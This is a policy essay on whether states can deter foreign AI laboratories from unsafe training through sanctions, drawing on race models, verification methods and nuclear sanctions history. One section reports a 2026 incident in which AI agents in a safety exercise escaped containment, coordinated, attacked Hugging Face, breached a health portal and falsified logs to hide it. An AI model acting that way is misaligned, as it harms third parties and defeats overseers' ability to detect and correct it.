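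Now suppose that a standing law raises the political cost of inaction to $3 billion. The left side of the inequality becomes $5.5 billion, and the government enforces the penalty. The laboratory's home state can reverse this decision without actually retaliating, by persuading the government that retaliation is 75% likely. The expected cost of enforcement then rises to $6 billion, so the threat of a penalty is no longer credible.

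A standing law can make it harder for a government not to act, because the law is a public promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the general technique, which international relations scholars call tying hands. A government arranges to face consequences if it breaks its word, but none if it keeps it. The paper focuses on how the United States could reassure its rivals, but the technique works for threats too. The BLADE Act's requirement that the President justify any waiver to Congress is a modest example.

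A statute also helps with what Patell and Guest call type shift, the possibility that the people in charge will be replaced or come to want something else. A new president can revoke an executive order without Congress but needs Congress to repeal a statute.

A government can't fully commit itself to imposing a penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Voters might also forgive a president who spared a foreign laboratory as part of a good trade deal. A foreign developer that remembers the suspension of the Affiliates Rule will lower its estimate of q.

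Threatening a larger penalty to make up for doubts about enforcement can backfire. A larger penalty usually costs the penalising state more and gives the other side more reason to retaliate, so the state may be less likely to impose it. In the original example, if raising L from $6 billion to $9 billion also cut q from 0.8 to 0.4, the expected loss would fall from $2.4 billion to $1.8 billion, and the laboratory would skip the tests.

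### A laboratory with little left to lose

L is the extra loss from the new penalty, not the total harm sanctions have done to the laboratory. Suppose the laboratory already cannot buy American chips because of its military links, and a safety penalty could take only its remaining foreign business, worth $1.5 billion. Even if the laboratory were certain to be caught and punished, it would lose less than the $2 billion it gains by skipping the tests.

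Existing controls seriously weaken any American threat against the Chinese developers they already restrict. Each penalty for another offence leaves less for a safety penalty to take away. A government that wants to deter unsafe training should therefore want the developer to have something valuable that the government can take away, such as a yearly supply of chips or a large group of paying customers. Politicians who regard the developer as a military threat will want to deny it such benefits from the start.

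Economists use the term marginal deterrence for the incentive to commit a smaller offence instead of a larger one. If a laboratory loses everything for training slightly above a limit, the penalty gives it no further reason to stay below ten times the limit. Penalties that rise with the size of the run, or with each week it continues, would preserve some reason to stop.

### Obeying has to bring relief

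The inequality assumes that a laboratory which trains safely escapes the penalty. But it might still face one because of faulty evidence, a military customer or a trade dispute unrelated to AI.

Let r be the chance that a safe laboratory suffers the same penalty anyway. If the home state covers nothing, being unsafe adds only (p × q − r) × L to a laboratory's expected loss. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.8, an unsafe laboratory faces a 40% chance of losing $6 billion. If a safe one faces a 15% chance of losing the same amount, testing reduces the expected loss by only $1.5 billion, which is less than the $2 billion the laboratory gives up by testing. If the government punished only unsafe laboratories, testing would reduce the expected loss by $2.4 billion, enough for the threat to work.

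A laboratory already under sanctions needs to believe that testing would get them lifted. That may be harder than believing the original threat, because the penalising state could want to keep a competitor weak. The Entity List adds to the doubt, since one department's vote can keep a company on it. Patell and Guest's argument about credible commitments applies here too, because a promise of relief will influence the laboratory only if it expects the government to keep it. A statutory exit clause like the one for trade-secret theft would help by binding the government to lift the sanctions once the conditions were met.

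A government can also offer the laboratory a new reward for complying. *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), studies a deal in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The paper finds that such a deal can sometimes be self-enforcing. In the inequality, the reward adds to what the laboratory loses by cheating, and the penalising state must provide it even when everyone complies.

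### When a state thinks its security depends on winning

In all these calculations, B is a commercial gain. If A's government believes that the first country with a sufficiently powerful AI system will dominate the others, it may order the laboratory to continue training, or may promise to cover the laboratory's losses.

Suppose a developer thinks that skipping tests raises its chance of winning by five percentage points, and that winning is worth $1 trillion. The expected gain is $50 billion. If the chance of detection and punishment is 40%, the penalty would have to exceed $125 billion to outweigh that gain. Patell and Guest argue that if powerful AI brings massive economic growth, sums that look very large today may come to seem trivial.

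Formal models of safety races show why such a belief is dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its precautions, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's level of precautions.

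Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Suppose there are n teams, with ability ranging from 0 to µ. When the teams don't know anyone's ability, including their own, each settles on precautions of µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams and both µ and enmity (e) set to 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams take full precautions and the risk disappears. With five teams and enmity still at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%. The risk also rises when µ is lower, meaning that skipping precautions makes up for a lack of ability more easily.

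The model is deliberately simple and its percentages are not forecasts, but it is useful here because it separates two reasons a state might race, to gain from winning and to avoid losing. A threat of fines or lost chips reduces how much a developer gains from winning. If e is close to 1, the state is racing mainly to avoid losing, and a fine does little to change that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance gives a larger chance of victory.

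Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of the catastrophe itself won't deter a country once a race is under way. If the country expects its rival to go ahead anyway, waiting doesn't protect it from the rival's mistakes. It then faces the same loss from catastrophe whether it deploys or waits, so that loss doesn't affect its decision. A liability that falls only on the country that deploys an unsafe system does affect the decision, which is a point in favour of penalties. But in Tan's two-player model, the liability removes the incentive to deploy too early only if it is at least as large as both players' combined losses from ruin. No government could collect that much, and ordinary trade sanctions would fall far short of it.

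Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. In their model, two states decide whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause out of self-interest if they think losing control would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning. If they fear it less and are almost level with each other, both race.

The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they cover different stages. In Tan's paper, countries are already racing and assume their rival will speed up, while in the paper by Roussel and colleagues, they can still choose whether to race. A threat of penalties probably has a better chance of working at the earlier stage, before a government has convinced itself that stopping would only let someone else win.

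Roussel and colleagues also describe a case they call Subversion, in which the leader pauses out of fear and the country behind sees a small chance to overtake it. A penalty may be most effective here, because a moderate loss could outweigh such an unlikely gain, whereas a state that is level with its rival has much more to gain. Winning may also be worth less than governments think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a winner would find it hard to keep a decisive lead, because rivals could steal its models or copy them by distillation. If A's government accepted that, B would shrink towards a size that sanctions can match.

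### Withholding chips, or breaking the machines

A government that doubts that its threats will work can turn to denial, keeping chips from the laboratory so that it cannot train the model, whatever the laboratory thinks of p or q. An export ban is a punishment if the laboratory could end it by running the tests, and otherwise it is only denial.

Denying chips doesn't require the government to prove a breach, though it does require catching smugglers. The government also accepts the drawbacks of denial at the start, so it isn't later tempted to forgive an offence that has already happened. But denial affects careful and careless laboratories alike, so it gives neither a reason to improve. A government that has already withheld all its chips also can't use the threat of withholding them.

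In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind a leader that has stopped needs 12 months to catch up, but would need only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. The 12-month figure is longer than the six months that Scher and colleagues estimated, because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. These figures describe an assumed scenario, but they suggest that denying a developer chips can delay it considerably.

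They also suggest that chip controls would not slow the follower's main source of early progress. At the start, about 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and the rest comes from its own research. Gan finds that slowing either source lengthens the catch-up time. Chip controls slow the follower's own research, so a government would need other measures, such as better security or rules on distillation, to slow the spread of ideas.

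Denial could also make a rival more reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Stafford and colleagues assume that e is below 1, so even bitter rivals would rather lose than share a disaster.

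A laggard doesn't cut corners on safety if it has little chance of winning or if hostility is only moderate. But when hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners because it has no other hope of winning. The danger then falls if it catches up. Chip export controls may therefore reduce the risk if they leave a hostile rival far behind, but might increase it if they leave the rival just behind. Nobody can set the controls precisely enough to be sure of leaving it far behind.

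Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a much harsher threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, states would disable any rival project that aimed at superintelligence, preferably through covert action or cyberattack, with military force as a last resort. This threat doesn't depend on how much the developer values money, so it avoids the main weakness of commercial penalties against a state that thinks its security is at stake. But it could also start a war, a risk that Barnett and Scher (2025) rate as high in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They think the arrangement could be stable only if states can see each other's projects clearly and those projects remain vulnerable, and both conditions may be temporary.

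### Could deterrence make the danger worse?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise several objections to the sabotage proposal that partly apply to sanctions. A state could misread what a rival is doing and attack the wrong data centre. Deterrence might be temporary, because better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers train dangerous models without large clusters of chips. States that expect to confront each other may also build AI systems designed to seek power over an adversary, and such systems would be harder to control.

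The risk of punishing the wrong laboratory is much less worrying for a trade penalty. Such a mistake would be unjust and would probably anger a foreign government, but the government that imposed the penalty could reverse it. The objection that deterrence is temporary is just as strong for trade penalties, since smaller and more scattered training runs would be harder to detect.

Sanctions could also increase enmity. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula for two teams with µ = 1, increasing enmity (e) from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%. A penalty that made a laboratory slightly more careful could do more harm than good if it also convinced the laboratory's government that losing to the penalising state would be intolerable.

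A laboratory can reduce p by testing more or by hiding its work better, and hiding may be easier. It could publish less, split its runs between sites and keep its best models for internal use. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms' internal capabilities stay hidden for a time, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about openness. In their example with two teams and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn each other's abilities. However, their teams choose precautions once and cannot reward a rival for slowing down, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can adjust as they go. Over several years, laboratories seem to behave more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, so the incentive to hide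 is a real drawback of punishing what inspectors find.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply to their own objections that a race without deterrence is dangerous too, because it also raises the risk of war and leaves less time to learn how to control AI systems. They cannot say which course carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation, but they think deterrence deserves consideration because it might allow more time. Gan's results give another reason not to leave a foreign developer alone. If the follower keeps racing, some safety rules that lower the leader's own risk raise the risk for the world, because the follower catches up when both are already highly capable.

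The reply is more convincing if the penalising state also restrains its own developers. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider firms that fear a disaster enough to stop, but only if their rival stops too. When each is slow to find out that the other has stopped, or doubts that the other ever would, both may race until the disaster happens. A laboratory in A that watches American companies continue will expect to gain a lot by continuing too, and the threatened penalty has to outweigh that gain. If those companies have visibly stopped, the gain, B, is smaller and the same penalty may be enough.

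## Could unsafe training abroad be detected and proved?

The chance of detection, p, depends on proving several facts. If the government of country B suspects the laboratory in A, it must show that a large training run took place, that this laboratory ran it, and that the run broke a safety rule. Satellites and sales records can help a good deal to show that the run took place. The breach is the hardest to prove, because the same computing cluster can do safe or unsafe work, and a skipped test or a weak containment system may leave traces only in the developer's own files.

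Researchers have mostly studied this problem for treaties that let each side check the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Intelligence depends least on the other state's cooperation. B could also run a whistleblower programme without A's consent, though without useful features such as regular meetings with employees. Beyond these two layers, B must rely on weaker aids, such as satellite images, and on information from companies within its reach.

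### Finding a large training run

Chip sales are a good place to start. Scher and colleagues point out that even a secret government programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could account for much of the rest and leave around a million chips unexplained, which gives a high, rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

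An accuser who knows who owns the chips may still not know where they are. In principle, servers around the world could estimate a chip's location by sending it messages, because the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the chip's private key could fake its location.

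The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to establish where chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) lists inspections, sworn statements and location signals as acceptable methods. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify their chips' identity and location with Nvidia's software, which covers more than 100,000 processors. Both measures are meant to stop smuggling. They would not show what a chip is computing and would miss chips that A makes for itself.

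Satellites can look for data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they reliably reveal those above about 10 megawatts, enough power for some 10,000 H100 chips. A site that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment resembles a hotel's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open study, in which an automated classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding small sites.

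Electricity records could also help, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night. But A's utilities would have to hand them over, and a similar pattern could come from a cryptocurrency mine or a refrigerated building.

Confirming that a data centre exists doesn't prove that it was used for a training run. If 10,000 chips each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, in about three days. In about 29 days they would pass 10^25 FLOP, above which the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations. But the same chips could instead be used for that month to run an existing model that answers customers' questions, and the data centre would look much the same in a satellite image.

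A developer can also spread training across many sites so that none is conspicuous. In distributed training, separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model and only occasionally combine what they have learned, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough to link them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer that never puts more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place. The developer could pass 10^25 FLOP with about $31 million of hardware at 34 sites, at roughly three times the cost of training in one data centre. For 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, it would need $3.8 billion of hardware at 4,706 sites.

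These figures are less alarming for frontier training than for the legal thresholds. Rahman estimates that the 10^26 FLOP run would produce a model only as good as an efficient, centralised run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Small sites lack the memory for a suitably large model, so the developer would have to train a smaller one on far more data than is efficient. But a laboratory hiding only from satellites could use larger sites, with several thousand chips each, and lose less efficiency. Even if someone found one of those sites, they might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run.

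Rahman thinks nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, but Koopmanschap and Barten say a determined state might conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The largest runs therefore seem fairly detectable, while smaller or deliberately scattered runs seem much harder to detect.

### Tying the run to a developer

The owner of a data centre is often not its user. 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave researchers "in the dark about who uses it". Epoch AI was describing the United States, where researchers can read building permits and company documents. Identifying the user would be harder in a more secretive country.

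Cloud companies know who pays them, and the American rules of November 2026 on remote access to chips should give officials more of that information. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives a company from China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed above, reaching 10^25 FLOP on 750 chips would take more than a year, so a frontier run on rented American chips would normally be far over the limit.

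The Commerce Department expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on who owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also covers remote access used to train models for restricted customers. This makes it harder for those customers to hide behind an intermediary.

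This export control is based on the customer's nationality and has no safety test, so a French laboratory would not trigger it by renting chips. The records also wouldn't help much if the laboratory in A trained at home on chips it already owned. But a safety law could use similar records, especially if third countries cooperated. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

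### Showing that the run broke a rule

Even if B establishes that the laboratory in A trained a model above the size at which outside tests become compulsory, it must still show that nobody tested the previous model. An outside company may have tested it confidentially, and B can hardly prove from a distance that none did. A containment rule is even harder to check, because B would need to know how the laboratory configured its computers.

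Power use might show whether a cluster is training a model or serving customers. Baker and colleagues think such measurements are too coarse to verify detailed rules, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that they would work well against a state trying to deceive. Power measurements also could not show whether a laboratory had run its safety tests.

Inspectors inside the data centre could learn far more. They could compare a chip's memory with the work the developer had declared, or rerun part of the training on computers that both governments trust. All of this requires A's consent, and much of the technology isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of development. In 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, still called for more research and testing before governments settle on practical arrangements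 (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*).

Without inspectors, the best evidence of a breach will probably come from insiders. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues, and any of them might have noticed a missing safeguard. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a violator could confine the work to a small, closely watched group and AI systems may replace many of the employees who might report it. An employee in A who contacts B's government also risks being treated as a spy.

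Intelligence agencies have a better record of detecting nuclear violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of finding them itself. But spying depends on imperfect security. Barnett and Scher note that the threat of sabotage requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists but open enough for rival states to see their progress. Penalties involve the same conflict, because if the laboratory protects its model better against thieves, which B should welcome, B will also find it harder to learn what happened in training.

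Anyone can test a model after release, particularly if the developer publishes it for download. Such tests can show that the model helps users attack computer networks, for example, or that a simple trick gets round its refusals. They reveal much less about how the model was trained, and nothing about models the developer keeps for internal use. Evaluation science is also immature, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge, so a model's failure to do something dangerous in a test is weak evidence that it can't.

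B could avoid some of these difficulties by making the developer prove its own compliance. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself an offence. Treating refusal this way is reasonable when a state has accepted inspections, but harder to justify for the laboratory in A, which never agreed to answer B's questions and may break A's secrecy laws if it does.

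### What should trigger a penalty?

The difficulty of proof depends heavily on what the law forbids.

| Trigger | What the accuser must prove | Evidence without A's consent | When it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | One run exceeded a set number of operations | Chip sales, satellites and cloud records; better on capacity than on use | During training, or before it if plans leak |
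| Measured capability | A model can do something the law defines as dangerous | Tests if the model is public; otherwise intelligence | Usually after training |
| Missing safeguards | The developer omitted a required test or control | Mostly insiders and intelligence | Before training, if the accuser finds out in time |
| Harmful incident | A particular model caused the harm | Victims' records, often with gaps that only the developer can fill | After the harm |

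A breach of a computing threshold is the easiest violation to prove and allows early action, but computing power is a crude measure of danger. The threshold applies equally to careful and reckless laboratories, and it becomes outdated as developers learn to train capable models with fewer operations. Missing safeguards are much closer to what a safety law is about, but they are the hardest for outsiders to see.

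A law could combine the two. Anyone training above the threshold would first have to file a certificate from a recognised tester, and B would only need to prove the size of the run and that no certificate was filed. B could check its own register instead of having to establish whether the laboratory in A had run tests somewhere. Testers could still be careless or dishonest, and A's government might forbid its companies to file. But if a laboratory filed nothing, B would know that it had received a clear instruction and ignored it.

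Incidents are easier to detect than unsafe training. Hospital staff would notice a hack without satellite imagery, and the public would probably support a penalty. But a penalty that comes after the harm isn't much use if the accident is as large as the ones that motivate these laws.

### When most accusations are false

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce more false accusations than correct ones. Suppose there are 100 large training runs abroad in a year and 5 of them are unsafe. The detector catches 80% of unsafe runs and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, it will flag 4 of the 5 unsafe runs and 9.5 of the 95 safe ones, so about 70% of the accusations will be false.

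Such a detector could still deter unsafe training. In the earlier example, the penalty was $6 billion and the laboratory gained $2 billion by skipping the tests. If the government acts on 80% of flags, an unsafe laboratory has a 64% chance of being penalised and a safe one has an 8% chance. Skipping the tests then adds about $3.4 billion to the laboratory's expected penalty, which is more than the $2 billion it would gain, so it runs them. However, most of the laboratories the government penalised would have done nothing wrong.

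The more unsafe training the threat of penalties deterred, the larger the share of accusations that would be false. If only 1 run in 100 were unsafe, the same detector would make about 12 false accusations for each correct one. Officials who saw few real violations might even conclude that they needed to look harder, and loosen the standard of evidence.

A second check helps a lot if it is independent of the first. With the same error rates, it would confirm 3.2 of the 4 correct accusations and only 0.95 of the 9.5 false ones. More than three-quarters of the remaining accusations would be correct, and skipping the tests would still add about $3 billion to a laboratory's expected loss. But two analysts studying the same satellite image are not independent checks. Cloud records and an insider's testimony would be a better pair, though B will seldom have both.

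The law would not force B to be this careful, because the standard of proof for an Entity List entry or a British designation is low. People outside the government are harder to convince. Allies who are asked to join in will want evidence, and so will other developers, who otherwise can't tell whether safe conduct protects them. But publishing intelligence may expose its source, and US officials have already accused one Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, while publishing little evidence. To clear its name, a wrongly accused laboratory might also have to reveal secrets, because its training records are among the most valuable it has and a foreign government might need to see them.

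### Would developers hide their accidents?

Much of what outsiders know about dangerous behaviour inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face noticed and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out during a safety exercise, according to its later technical report. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* adds that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, and that Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

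The victim could see the break-in, but seeing that containment had failed required access to OpenAI's systems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Satellite images of OpenAI's data centres would have shown an outside government none of this. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, there would have been no victim to report it.

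Federal law did not specifically require OpenAI to tell the government. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* says that no federal statute or regulation requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, although some states have passed reporting laws. It adds that neither American nor Chinese companies provide the information their governments would need for the incident channel the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026. The channel also has no means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

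If any such disclosure could lead a foreign government to freeze the company's assets, the company's lawyers would advise it to investigate quietly, write less down and keep outside researchers away. Other laboratories would lose the chance to learn from the accident, and B would lose some of the best evidence it is likely to get. This problem is worst when incidents trigger the penalty, but it exists under the other triggers too, because an honest account of an accident often reveals a missing safeguard.

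Legal protection for self-reporting can reduce the problem if it cuts the penalty enough. If outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering a laboratory's accident and the full penalty is $6 billion, staying silent has an expected cost of $1.2 billion. If a law halved the penalty for laboratories that come forward, they would still lose $3 billion by reporting, so they would stay silent. The reduced penalty must be less than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery, so a government that is bad at detecting accidents has to forgive more.

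Full forgiveness would let a laboratory take a risk knowing that a prompt confession would protect it. The law could deal with this by protecting laboratories that report accidents, but not those that deliberately break the rules, and by making protection conditional on repairs. It could also penalise concealing an accident more heavily than the accident itself.

A foreign developer has less reason than a domestic one to trust the offer. It may suspect that B will use the report to find other grounds for sanctions, such as a military customer, and its own government may not let it report to B. The developer could instead report to A's regulator, which would pass on a warning through a channel between governments. B would agree not to penalise anyone on the basis of what it learned there. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would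 each first need a domestic system that requires major companies to report serious incidents.

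## Have standing penalties deterred states and companies in other fields?

No government has penalised a foreign laboratory for unsafe training, so the closest evidence comes from other fields where one state has threatened in advance to punish conduct abroad. Penalties over nuclear weapons have the longest record and a large body of research. They fell mostly on governments and cut off aid, arms, loans and technology.

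### Nuclear penalties written in advance

In 1976, two years after India's first nuclear test, Congress adopted the Symington Amendment. It bars most US aid to any country that trades in uranium-enrichment equipment or technology outside international safeguards, the inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in civilian use. The Glenn Amendment followed in 1977, according to Hathaway's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000).

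The Glenn Amendment punishes a state without nuclear weapons that tests one, receives one, or seeks designs or components for one. Such a state loses most aid, American arms, US government credit, American bank loans to its government, and American exports of many civilian goods with military uses (Highsmith 2023, *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?*). The United States must also oppose loans to it from international lenders, and in the past this opposition has been enough to block them. A president can waive the penalties for a country that only sought designs or components. After a test, only Congress can lift them, by passing a new law.

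By the earlier inequality, this is about as good as a threat can get. Seismometers around the world would detect almost any test, the president has no legal discretion to ignore one, and a government considering a test can look up the consequences.

Presidents found the Symington Amendment easier to set aside. President Carter found Pakistan in violation in 1979 because it was secretly building an enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets. Pakistan received American aid under presidential waivers between 1982 and 1990 while continuing its nuclear programme.

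### Countries that never started

Pakistan's case may make the laws look weaker than they are. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions mainly affected countries that never began a weapons programme. He combined statistics on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 with a new dataset of US nonproliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

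Miller expects a threat to work if it is credible and the threatened country depends heavily on the United States. In the book that followed, he measured dependence by trade, aid and American troops stationed in the country. Congress made the threat credible only in the late 1970s, so dependence should have started to matter around then. The data fit this prediction. After 1976, the more a country depended on the United States, the less likely it was to pursue nuclear weapons. According to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of him, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

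Sanctions imposed after a programme had started succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases, about 14%, as Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a collection of reviews of Miller's book. Fuhrmann compares judging sanctions by this figure to judging a speed limit by the number of tickets the police write. That number leaves out the drivers who slowed down, and those who do get tickets have often decided that speeding is worth a fine.

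An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 50 governments consider building a bomb, and 40 of them depend on the United States while the other 10 barely deal with it. The threat of US sanctions stops 36 of the dependent governments. The remaining 14 governments start programmes and are sanctioned. The sanctions persuade 3 of the 4 dependent governments that had doubted the threat to stop, but none of the 10 that barely deal with the United States. Anyone who counts only imposed sanctions will find 3 successes in 14 cases, or 21%, although the policy as a whole stopped 39 of the 50 governments, or 78%.

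This reasoning is called a selection effect, and it can be abused. If every country without a bomb counts as a hidden success, no evidence could show that the threat had failed, and many of those countries may never have wanted a bomb. Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 is valuable because its results could contradict the theory.

Miller also explains the few cases in which imposed sanctions worked. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before Congress passed its laws, so they hadn't expected the penalty. Iraq, and Iran for a time, faced much broader international sanctions than they had probably expected. He concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, that a credible threat can stop a programme already under way if the country is dependent and had underestimated the risk. A new AI penalty might surprise some laboratories in the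 same way, but it could do so only once.

### What else held countries back

Other things changed in the same years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970, and in the mid-1970s the main exporters of nuclear equipment formed a group to restrict sales. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the roundtable, thinks these changes are difficult to separate from the effect of American policy. Andrew Coe adds that the Soviet Union was working for the same goal, because each superpower expected that if it armed its allies, the other would do the same. Miller's result holds when he accounts for NPT membership, though Fuhrmann suspects that the treaty may still explain part of the change after 1976.

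Cleary is more sceptical in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*. He examines American efforts in the 1970s to dissuade Iran, South Korea and Pakistan from making nuclear fuel, and to intervene in a nuclear deal between West Germany and Brazil, and concludes that optimism about US influence is misplaced. Much of this happened before the new laws or just as they were introduced, so it is weaker evidence against a standing threat than against improvised pressure.

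The bigger problem with applying the nuclear record to AI is that almost all of America's friends without nuclear weapons had promised under the NPT not to build them, and had accepted inspections. US law therefore punished them for breaking their own promise, often with inspectors in place to detect it. The laboratory in country A has made no such promise, and nobody inspects it. The nuclear cases are much better evidence that unilateral penalties can enforce an agreed rule than that they can replace one.

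The United States could also threaten to withdraw more than trade. Its tools against proliferation included alliances, defence commitments and the stationing of American forces (Bell, 2023). Taiwan and South Korea risked losing American protection against much larger or heavily armed neighbours. Few AI penalties could impose a comparable loss, and nobody has proposed withdrawing protection from an ally because one of its companies skipped a test.

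Rewards have had a mixed record too. Miller finds them less effective than sanctions, but Coe disputes the comparison. He points out that France and Pakistan expected to receive their rewards whether or not they gave up their programmes, so the offers gave them no reason to stop. Similarly, a supplier that offered laboratories chips in return for testing would have to be willing to stop the shipments if they did not test.

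### The tests of 1998

India exploded five nuclear devices in May 1998, and Pakistan responded with six later that month. The United States imposed sanctions on both countries under the Glenn Amendment. Strobe Talbott, a senior State Department official, defended the sanctions partly as a way to discourage other governments from doing the same.

Congress soon began to undo the sanctions on India and Pakistan. In July 1998 it exempted financing for food and farm exports for a year, and in October it gave the president power to waive other sanctions. Clinton used that power in November, according to Medalia and Rennack's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* (1998), which also records the earlier changes. The sanctions were also hurting Americans, and the chairman of the U.S.-India Business Council complained that they threatened to hurt American companies most. After the attacks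 of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*.

The threat of sanctions failed even though a nuclear test was almost certain to be detected and punished. The possible loss was also large, at least for Pakistan, which had $30 billion of foreign debt and only $600 million in foreign-exchange reserves when the sanctions arrived, according to Dawn's *The cat-and-mouse game of US sanctions on nuclear Pakistan*. It tested anyway, within weeks of its main enemy, India. This case should worry supporters of AI penalties most, because it suggests that even a near-certain and painful penalty can fail to deter a government that thinks its security is at stake.

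India's and Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 don't contradict Miller's theory, since both countries had nuclear programmes before Congress passed the sanctions laws. The threat of sanctions may also have delayed India's second test, which came 24 years after its first, but India had other reasons to wait.

Highsmith, who worked on these sanctions as a State Department lawyer, writes that both economies suffered for much longer than the sanctions lasted, partly because they lost foreign investment. Something similar could happen to an AI laboratory, because a government can remove it from a sanctions list in a day but can't order investors and suppliers to come back.

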